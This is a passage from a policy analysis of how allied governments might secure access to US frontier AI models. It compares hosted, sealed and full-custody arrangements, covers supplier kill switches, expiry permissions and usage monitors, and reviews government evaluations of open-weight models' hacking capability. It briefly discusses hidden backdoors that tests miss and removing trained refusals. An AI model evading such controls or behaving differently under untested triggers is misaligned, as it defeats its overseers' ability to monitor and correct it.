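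A promise from the government that can order the cut-off would be worth more. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate standing assurances like those countries use for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Woodward and Rogoyski also want suppliers to preserve access for allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators even when they have to close the service to everyone else.

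When Chavez wrote in February 2026, the US government had not guaranteed partners uninterrupted access or the right to keep operating if American policy changed. The White House's science and technology office was promising them "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology", by which it meant control over how they configure and use the systems. The chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure would remain American or under American control. Partners that accepted these terms could get faster deals through the American AI Exports Program.

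Chavez thinks this may be enough for some countries. For the others, he suggests clearer terms on when Washington may suspend a service, and the right to leave a vendor and continue elsewhere. With a hosted closed model, the right to continue elsewhere is of little use unless the partner can obtain the weights when it leaves.

Satellite navigation suggests that even close allies may not rely on each other's promises of access. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski expect assurances about AI to be even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and have duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

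Promises of continued access are still useful. A tax office that could manage without its model for three weeks does not need to hold the weights, and published criteria for suspending access would at least help it judge the risk. An agency that must keep working through a dispute with Washington needs a model that the US government cannot cut off.

### Hosting in the partner's country

A supplier can also run the model in a data centre on the partner's territory. This shortens the distance data travels and can keep records within the country. It may also give the host government some bargaining power. But the French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting data and computing on French soil would not stop anyone from activating a kill switch on American services.

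In the June cut-off, companies that used the Anthropic models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time as direct customers, because the order bound Anthropic as the supplier, whoever ran the data centre. Local hosting does not remove the CLOUD Act problem either if an American company still controls the records. A European operator might solve that, but Capgemini's chief operating officer told Reuters that European cloud alternatives can cost up to 40 per cent more.

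### Open-weight models

A partner that downloads an open-weight model gets full custody of the weights without negotiating with anyone. The obvious candidates are Chinese models. Germany's data protection authority and Italy's regulator acted against DeepSeek's app in 2025 because of what it did with users' data. The Atlantic Council notes that those measures do not apply to DeepSeek's models when they run on a user's own hardware, since no data then goes to China.

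Some governments are already choosing this route. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, according to RUSI. In July 2026, 29 countries established a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promised to help developing countries build AI capacity.

The appeal of Chinese models is a good reason to offer allies a model whose weights they can hold, but that model could be an open one. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The Atlantic Council calls it the strongest open release from a Western laboratory but says it still trails the Chinese leaders. Until a Western open model catches up, an ally that wants to hold the best weights available to it will have to choose between downloading a Chinese model and making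 a special arrangement with an American supplier.

Much government work doesn't need the best model. The Atlantic Council argues that an organisation can fine-tune a smaller open model on its own records and get better results on its own work than from a hosted general-purpose model. This is plausible for sorting invoices, but less so for finding unknown flaws in a power grid's software. In July 2026, British and American government testers still found a material gap between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models on hacking tasks.

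Open weights have political risks too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A trade group representing 179 founders and member companies wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department in protest. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. If Washington restricts these models for its own firms and its allies, a partner using one as a fallback will depend on the same government as it does for the closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski propose storing lawfully obtained weights locally, along with enough hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving K3, well above the minimum needed to load it.

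That advice is one part of what they call a layered strategy, along with negotiated guarantees, pooled regional capability, training people, and basic cyber security. They recommend that important services use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model on domestic machines as a fallback. Operators would regularly rehearse the switch for security-critical work. A repeat of June would then make the service worse without stopping it. They estimate that domestic infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

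Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy allows for running licensed closed weights on the same machines but works without them. A partner asking for closed weights therefore has to show what it would gain over an open-weight fallback, because comparing the transfer with having no model at all overstates the case for it.

### Building a model together

Allies could also train their own frontier model. The French AI and Digital Council insists that Europe must, because it can lose the most advanced cybersecurity tools overnight if it relies on American or Chinese models. In Britain, BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies have announced plans for what they call a fully sovereign frontier model.

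Woodward and Rogoyski's figures show why most states cannot keep pace. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, which together would hold fewer than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American site. The EU would also have to import the chips. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Pooling resources lets small states afford shared computing and national-language models, but it does not help a ministry that needs a frontier model this year.

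Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that allies pool resources with the United States instead. Allied governments and companies would help pay for the largest training runs, on clusters in the United States protected by American security agencies. The US government would probably make the final decisions and consult the others, who could always threaten to withdraw.

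Belfield compares two ways for the partnership to share the finished model. It could host the model centrally and give users in every member country access over a network, which would lower the risk of theft and misuse. Or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which could fine-tune the model for local purposes and offer access to their own users. Running the model in several places would also reduce delays. Belfield says that for a transfer, the sites would have to be secure enough, and someone, perhaps an international agency, would have to monitor the licence holders to prevent copying and dangerous fine-tuning.

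He likens this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to nuclear power stations under inspection. The comparison supports licensing and inspection, but it makes inspection seem more effective than it would be for model weights. Inspectors can find out that uranium is missing by weighing it, but they have no equivalent check for a copied file.

Central hosting would also leave allies exposed to the problem of June 2026, since Washington could still close the service. Transferring the weights to licensed entities would protect allies better. This is the only proposal here in which allies would receive frontier weights as a normal part of membership, and no government has adopted it.

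### A copy that ages

The most serious objection to custody is that the copy ages, and the partner still needs the supplier for the next one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provides a rough measure. In its simulated attack on a company network, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model of eighteen months before. If progress was steady, the newest model's lead over a frozen copy would grow like this:

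After 6 months: 6^(6/18) ≈ 1.8 times as many steps

After 12 months: 6^(12/18) ≈ 3.3 times as many steps

The growth cannot continue forever, because the exercise has a fixed number of steps. For other work, an older model stays useful for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski say defenders do not need a frontier model to sort security logs, decide which software to patch first or review code. They still call an older model "a floor, not parity", because attackers may be using newer ones.

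Holding the weights helps a partner much more in a short crisis than in a dispute lasting years. If an ally had received the Anthropic models when they launched in June 2026, its copy would have been only about three weeks old when the hosted service returned. In a longer dispute, Washington could not switch off the old copy, but it could refuse to license replacement chips or order the supplier to withhold the next model. The partner would risk falling behind slowly instead of losing access suddenly, which would at least give it time to find another supplier.

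Open-weight models limit how long the partner benefits from holding transferred weights. Once anyone can download a model as good as the transferred copy, the partner gains nothing from the closed one except avoiding the trouble of switching. RUSI notes that people often put open models months behind the frontier, though the data behind these estimates are disputed. If the estimates are right, a transfer gives the partner a lead of months over a free download, unless the supplier keeps sending new versions.

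A transfer therefore makes sense only for a fairly narrow range of work that the best open model can't do but a closed model several months old still can. An agency's search for software flaws may fall in this range. Before asking for the weights, a partner can test whether its work qualifies by giving an open model and the closed one the same sample of its real tasks.

### What only custody provides

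Some of these needs can be met without giving the partner the weights. A locked machine on the partner's premises could keep the partner's data secret and work on a classified network. It could also keep running after the supplier cut off access, if the supplier had built it to run without renewed permission. But it would last only as long as its hardware. A partner that has to keep the same closed model running for years, against the supplier's wishes if necessary, needs to be able to load the weights onto a new server.

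A partner also needs its own copy of the weights to inspect them privately. A security agency, for example, may want to search the weights for hidden behaviour without revealing what it is looking for. A supplier can let visiting experts run tests on its own machines, but the supplier would then learn what they tested and could limit how deeply they looked.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem when the training data are secret. The supplier could build a training function into a locked machine so that the data never left the site, but the supplier would still decide which kinds of training the machine allowed. A partner needs custody of the weights if it wants to choose the training method itself and change the model in ways the supplier has not approved, including removing the model's refusals.

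Holding the weights is also the only way to use a closed model for something its supplier forbids. An intelligence service may have a lawful task that the model refuses and be unable to explain it to a foreign company. Because the supplier cannot hand over the weights for one task alone, it has to decide whether it trusts the service with every other use it forbids.

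## How much of a role the supplier should keep

A partner that needs more than an ordinary account can host the machines on its own premises without receiving a readable copy of the weights. The supplier can still update the model, monitor its use, or switch it off. Each power the supplier keeps helps it limit misuse, but also leaves the partner dependent on the supplier and on the government that can give the supplier orders.

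### Five arrangements

Most customers today have hosted access from abroad. The supplier can offer the same service from a data centre it runs in the partner's country. It can also install a managed system on the partner's premises and look after it over a network connection. A sealed, air-gapped system is also installed on the partner's premises, but it has no network connection and is designed so that people on site can use the model without being able to read the weights file. Under full custody, the partner receives a readable weights file and a licence that limits how it may use the file.

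An air gap cuts the system off from everyone outside, including the supplier, while a seal keeps the weights from the partner's own staff. A supplier can deliver one without the other, so people on site may be able to copy the model even when the system is air-gapped.

The table gives the usual answers for each arrangement, though a contract or a product's design can change some of them.

| | Hosted abroad | Hosted in the partner's country | Managed on the partner's premises | Sealed and air-gapped | Full custody |
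|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the decryption keys? | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier, which releases them to the machines over the network | The machines, once the supplier has loaded them | Partner |
| Who sees how people use the model? | Supplier | Supplier | Partner, and the supplier as far as the contract lets data flow back | Partner or its operator | Partner |
| Who can update it? | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier, over the network | Supplier prepares updates and staff on site install them | Partner, with new versions from the supplier or its own fine-tuning |
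| Who can stop it? | Supplier | Supplier, or the host state by closing the site | Supplier remotely, or the partner on site | Partner, or the supplier through an expiry date set beforehand | Partner |
| Who can fine-tune it? | Supplier, if it offers the service | Supplier, if it offers the service | Partner, with tools the supplier allows | Partner, if the supplier built in the tools | Partner, without technical limits |
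| What happens if relations break down? | Access ends at once | Access ends at once | Service ends when the supplier withdraws it | Model runs until it expires or the hardware fails | Model runs on, without help or new versions |

A supplier that moves from a managed system to a sealed one can no longer stop the model at will, but it keeps control over copying unless it grants full custody.

### What speaks for each

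Hosted access from abroad suits most ordinary work. The partner can use a new model as soon as the supplier releases it, and the supplier can repair a newly found weakness once for all its customers. The supplier can also compare activity across accounts, which helps it notice attackers like the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025. But a single order can close the service for everybody, as happened in June 2026.

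The supplier can still cut off access if the data centre is in the partner's country, but it takes on a new risk, because the host country's police and courts can reach the weights by entering the building or putting pressure on local staff. This arrangement makes most sense where the law requires records to stay in the country and the supplier trusts the host government.

A managed system on the partner's premises keeps the partner's data on site, while the supplier can still repair the software and withdraw the service. It also suits work that cannot wait for a distant server. In a customer comment published by Google, Junhee Lee, chief executive of the Korean company Samsung SDS, said that running Gemini locally made it possible to analyse factory sensor data in real time. However, the system's network connection is a weakness for both sides, because the supplier can use it to shut the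 system down and an intruder may be able to use it to get in.

Sealed systems are mainly for classified networks and for services that must keep running if they are cut off. The supplier cannot see how people use the model, so it has to trust the partner to police its own users. The partner still depends on the supplier for replacement parts and new versions.

If the partner has full custody of the weights, the supplier can influence their use only through the contract and its control over future versions. Full custody is hard to justify unless the partner has a need that only full custody can meet, such as inspecting the weights in secret.

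### How long a sealed model may run

A supplier cannot send a stop signal to a machine with no outside connection, but it can build in an expiry date. The machine runs only while it has a valid permission, which the supplier renews with a short code that somebody carries into the site. If the supplier refuses to renew during a dispute, the partner can keep running the model until the current permission expires, so the length of each permission matters.

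Suppose each permission lasts L days and the supplier renews it every R days. If the supplier stops renewing, the machine has between L − R and L days left, depending on when the last renewal took place. To be sure of surviving a cut-off of D days, the partner needs:

L ≥ D + R

The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. With weekly renewals, a permission long enough to outlast it would be:

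18 + 7 = 25 days

The same 25 days is the longest that a partner could keep using the model against the supplier's wishes after the last renewal, unless someone broke the seal. A supplier worried about misuse will want a short permission, while a partner worried about a long dispute with Washington will want one that lasts for years, but they can negotiate the length. An expiry date also lets the US government shut off the partner's use of the model after a delay, by ordering the supplier to stop renewing the permission.

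### Google's systems for NATO and Singapore

Google supplies Gemini to customers' own sites through Google Distributed Cloud, which comes in two versions. In the connected version, Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware, while the air-gapped version is fully disconnected and runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). The connected version matches the managed system in the table, and the air-gapped version is the closest commercial product to a sealed system.

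The available models have depended on the date and on whether the customer uses the air-gapped or connected version. SiliconANGLE reports that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the platform in August 2025. They were generally available in the air-gapped version, but connected customers had only a preview. In April 2026, Sambi announced a preview of the latest Flash models for connected customers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and said that Google already supported air-gapped customers. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so a partner that needs the strongest Gemini model should ask which Gemini version it would get and how soon updates would follow.

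Google's own staff need not run either version, although Google calls both managed products. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, customers can hire an approved partner company to install and operate the system. The air-gapped version can be managed without a connection to Google and "is built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The bill is computed on site, and the customer's usage does not appear in Google's online console. Google therefore cannot watch the system from outside. It could still set an expiry date that someone on site has to extend, and a partner should ask whether it does.

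On 24 November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract worth several million dollars with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. The agency chose the air-gapped version for classified work at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Google planned to install it over the following months and promised that NATO's sensitive data would stay on NATO territory under the agency's direct control.

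Google did not name Gemini in that announcement or say who would run the machines day to day. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the air-gapped version includes Gemini, though not necessarily all of Google's AI features. The deal is therefore good evidence that an American supplier will put a disconnected AI platform in allied territory, but weaker evidence of which frontier models NATO uses there.

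The centre works with Ukraine to draw lessons from the war with Russia. If it gives accounts on the system to Ukrainian staff, NATO will know who they are, but Google will have no live record of what they do. NATO would have to enforce any limit on who may use the model.

Google had won a comparable contract with the UK Ministry of Defence several months before the NATO deal, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

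Three Singaporean government bodies were among the early adopters of Gemini on the platform: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, which does technical work for national security; GovTech, which builds public digital services; and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other home-affairs departments. Ang Chee Wee, the Home Team agency's chief AI officer, told Google that the system would bridge the gap between the agency's on-premises data and the latest AI, and called it a "secure, managed platform". SiliconANGLE does not report whether each agency chose the connected version, to which Google can push updates, or the air-gapped one, where someone on site has to install them.

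Customers also get audit logs, detailed access controls and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chips process it. Google presents these features as ways for customers to control their data, but it has not promised NATO or Singapore a readable copy of Gemini. In these deals, "sovereignty" means that the customer controls where its data is kept and who may see it, but not the model itself, which Google still controls.

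Smaller developers have gone further. By 2025, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada were selling licences to run their commercial models on customers' own machines. Such a licence can give the customer nearly full custody, but neither company's models were then among the strongest in the world, so each had less to lose from a leak than a frontier developer would. Neither these licences nor Google's foreign contracts set a public precedent for giving a foreign state full custody of a closed frontier model.

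### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, is a domestic case. *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (Axios, January 2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would also use it. The plan included moving Venado to a classified network.

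On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on that network. Its researchers were to use the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages and preparing safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI's weights had to be inside the network, but the laboratory did not explain in its announcement how they got there or whether its staff could copy them. Without those details, we cannot firmly classify the arrangement as either a sealed system or full custody.

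Getting from the agreement to a running model took seven months, even with an American supplier and an existing government supercomputer, Venado. Some of that time went on moving Venado, which another site might not have to do, but a foreign partner would still need time for licences, site checks and delivery. It should expect its copy to be some months old on the first day of use unless the supplier agrees to deliver the newest version at the end of this process.

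OpenAI put a closed frontier model on Los Alamos National Laboratory's classified machine, but an ally cannot assume that it would get the same terms. The laboratory and the government that owns it are both subject to American law, and OpenAI did not need an export licence to deliver the weights.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most detailed public evidence of how much power a supplier has after delivery comes from two lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put models on the US government's classified networks. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

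The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little Anthropic could see of Claude Gov's use. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It kept the bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

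In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on those two bans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Days later he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

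Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and might contain hidden biases or backdoors. According to Michael, Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that this referred to a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

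Anthropic replied in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company said it could not see the deployed model and had no "kill switch" for it.

A declaration in the California case gave the technical details. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends once it supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The deployed model does not change or degrade on its own. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so an update means training a new model to replace the old one. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it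 in operations.

This account came from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it. By the time the California court ruled on 27 August, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

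The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and the appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the second law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering only deceptive or subversive conduct.

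The second designation is still in force despite Anthropic's victory in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

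### Influence without a switch

Michael's fear that a supplier could disable a model in mid-operation would be reasonable for hosted access, which Anthropic did cut off in June. But Anthropic could not have disabled Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. When relations between the two broke down, the Pentagon set its own 180-day timetable for removing Claude, and Amodei had already offered to help it move to another provider.

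A supplier still influences an air-gapped model through what it trained into the weights. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A health ministry with an air-gapped copy might have to wait for a new model, because nobody could change the old one from outside.

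The partner can protect itself by testing each version and refusing to install one that behaves worse. The Pentagon's testers gave models prompts that imitated real tasks and compared the answers with earlier results and human responses. The California court noted that the government had not explained why such tests would fail to find hidden biases. These tests are good at finding ordinary faults but less reliable against a supplier that wants to deceive, since a model could behave well until it received a prompt the testers never tried. The partner can at least keep the previous version installed so that it can switch back.

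The same facts should worry a supplier. Anthropic's alleged veto was a promise in a contract that two uses of Claude were forbidden, and Anthropic could neither see nor prevent those uses on the Pentagon's networks. A supplier that sends a sealed system to a foreign ministry will be in the same position unless it trains the model to refuse the forbidden work, and even trained refusals can fail.

A supplier that trains the refusals into the model can lose the customer, as the ruling in Washington showed. Commentators in the National Law Review think the decision reaches much further, and that the US government could now treat a hosted service as a supply chain risk because the provider can cut off a customer who does not pay, or an application because its developer can push updates. On that reading, an expiry date in a sealed system would count as a risk too. The ruling applies only to American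 procurement, but an allied defence ministry could reasonably adopt the same test. It would then reject most of the controls that make a supplier willing to deliver the model.

### Why a foreign customer is different

The Pentagon could put pressure on Anthropic in ways that no ally can. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Both the Pentagon and an ally could turn to other American suppliers, but Washington could restrict all of them from supplying the ally in the same dispute.

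The ally also needs American permission more often. Each new version of a closed model is another export, so the US government can block an update even when the supplier wants to send it.

Vetting is also harder across borders. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months checking Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work. An ally would need its own checks before letting the supplier's engineers into a classified site, and the supplier would want to know about the ally's staff and contractors. If the two sides cannot clear each other's people, a local operator has to run the system instead of the supplier's engineers.

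A leak would also be harder to investigate and remedy abroad. If model weights leak from an American laboratory, American investigators can search the site and question the staff. In an allied country, they would need the cooperation of a government that might itself be responsible. The supplier could sue that government, but states have wide immunity in foreign courts, and winning would not undo the leak.

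A supplier has good reason to keep more control over a foreign copy of its model than over one at Los Alamos, but a foreign partner also has more reason than the Pentagon to distrust that control. Negotiations should start from the arrangement that gives the supplier the most control while still meeting the partner's needs. A managed system will usually be enough for a tax office. A cyber agency on a classified network needs a sealed system, and most of the bargaining will be about how many days it may run without renewal.

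## What a diverted copy of this model would add

A seal can fail, and a trusted partner can let the wrong people use the model. Before agreeing to any of these arrangements, the supplier should work out how much harm a diverted copy of this particular model could do.

The measure to use is marginal risk, the extra harm that a diverted copy makes possible beyond what the same people could already do with published models. If a stolen model writes fraudulent emails no better than Kimi K3 does, the theft adds almost nothing, because K3 is free. If it can break into networks that defeat K3, the theft matters a great deal. As a rough formula:

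marginal risk = chance of diversion × (harm possible with the copy − harm possible with the best published model)

The chance of diversion depends on the recipient and the site. How much a diverted copy would add to attackers' capabilities depends on the model and the date, so the same weights may be too dangerous to hand over in March but harmless a year later. Published models are a better baseline for measuring this than hosted ones, because a supplier can cut off attackers who misuse a hosted model.

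### What the developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish capability thresholds, levels of danger at which they promise to protect a model more strongly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. In cyber security, a model rates High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It rates Critical if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. In biology and chemistry, High means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, and Critical includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

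In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship, at the Critical level for cyber security. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supports that rating. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with hardened services and no planted way in, and gave the models only the goal of taking control of the research division's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and devised new techniques. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

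The conditions favoured the attackers. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result closely matches OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it doesn't prove that Astra could get past a competent security team.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines a threshold called CBRN-3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic applied the matching protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company now has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). It rates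 Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2.

The thresholds also determine how well a developer has to guard the weights. At CBRN-3, Anthropic's weights had to be highly protected against theft by most attackers. Its measures, chosen with non-state thieves in mind, included limits on outbound traffic, control over the software on staff computers, and two-person authorisation for sensitive actions. OpenAI's 2025 framework required adequate security controls before the company could deploy a High model. At Critical, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified adequate controls.

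A supplier can hardly justify weaker protection abroad than it requires at home. Intelligence services would also target a foreign ministry's computer room, so Anthropic's 2025 standard is only a minimum for a site that holds a CB-1 model.

The thresholds do not measure marginal risk, however. OpenAI's test for novices in biology compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. A model could easily exceed that threshold and still add nothing to what people can download today, while another could stay below every threshold and be well ahead of any published model. To judge a transfer, the supplier also needs to know how capable the published models are.

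### How far published models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. It found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. This gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two (CAISI, 2026). The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests or train it on the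 answers by accident, so the private results are a better guide to what a thief would gain.

A gap in months also hides how much better the newer model is. CAISI uses a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of:

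10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. An attacker who can't risk many failures would value that difference.

The estimates are closer together for hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI tested them on longer attacks on simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for beginners to work for experts with ten years' experience. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the main simulated network, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025.

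CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched a closed model from four months earlier at hacking, but was six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

Security companies have reported smaller gaps, or none. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes tests by Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in its test applications, more than any of the five closed models the firm tried. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that the best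 of those five was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line. Because the free DeepSeek model found nearly all the flaws, the test could also show only a small advantage for any better model.

The evaluation company Vals tested a restricted OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model on an easier and a harder scenario. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, OpenAI's model met about 81 per cent of all the goals and DeepSeek's met 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 goals in that scenario, and DeepSeek's met 21.

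A diverted copy would matter most against harder targets. It may add little to routine attacks, because the free tools are already good. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The most useful comparison is the British and American governments' evaluation of Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. They used two tests.

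ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, scores how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The most capable closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 achieved it for none.

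The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

These results point to two kinds of advantage. On the simulated network, an attacker with K3 can make up for its lower success rate by trying again. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

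1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

That is about what the best closed models achieve in a single attempt. The estimate rests on one success, and a real defender might notice the failed attempts, but it suggests that stealing a better model would mainly save this attacker time. K3 never achieved code execution, however, so there is no success rate for estimating how many attempts an attacker would need.

Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only a selection of tests on it. They based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is less certain than the other models' scores. The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the end. The closed models ran without their outer safeguards, so their results overstate what customers could do with the products. This is still the right comparison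 for a theft, because a stolen copy would not have those safeguards either. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

If published models trail by G months, a closed model released today should have a published equal in about G months. A copy that is already A months old when someone steals it keeps its lead for:

G − A months

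The table uses Epoch AI's overall average of four months, the upper end of AISI's range for hacking, and the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It assumes the theft happens on the day of delivery.

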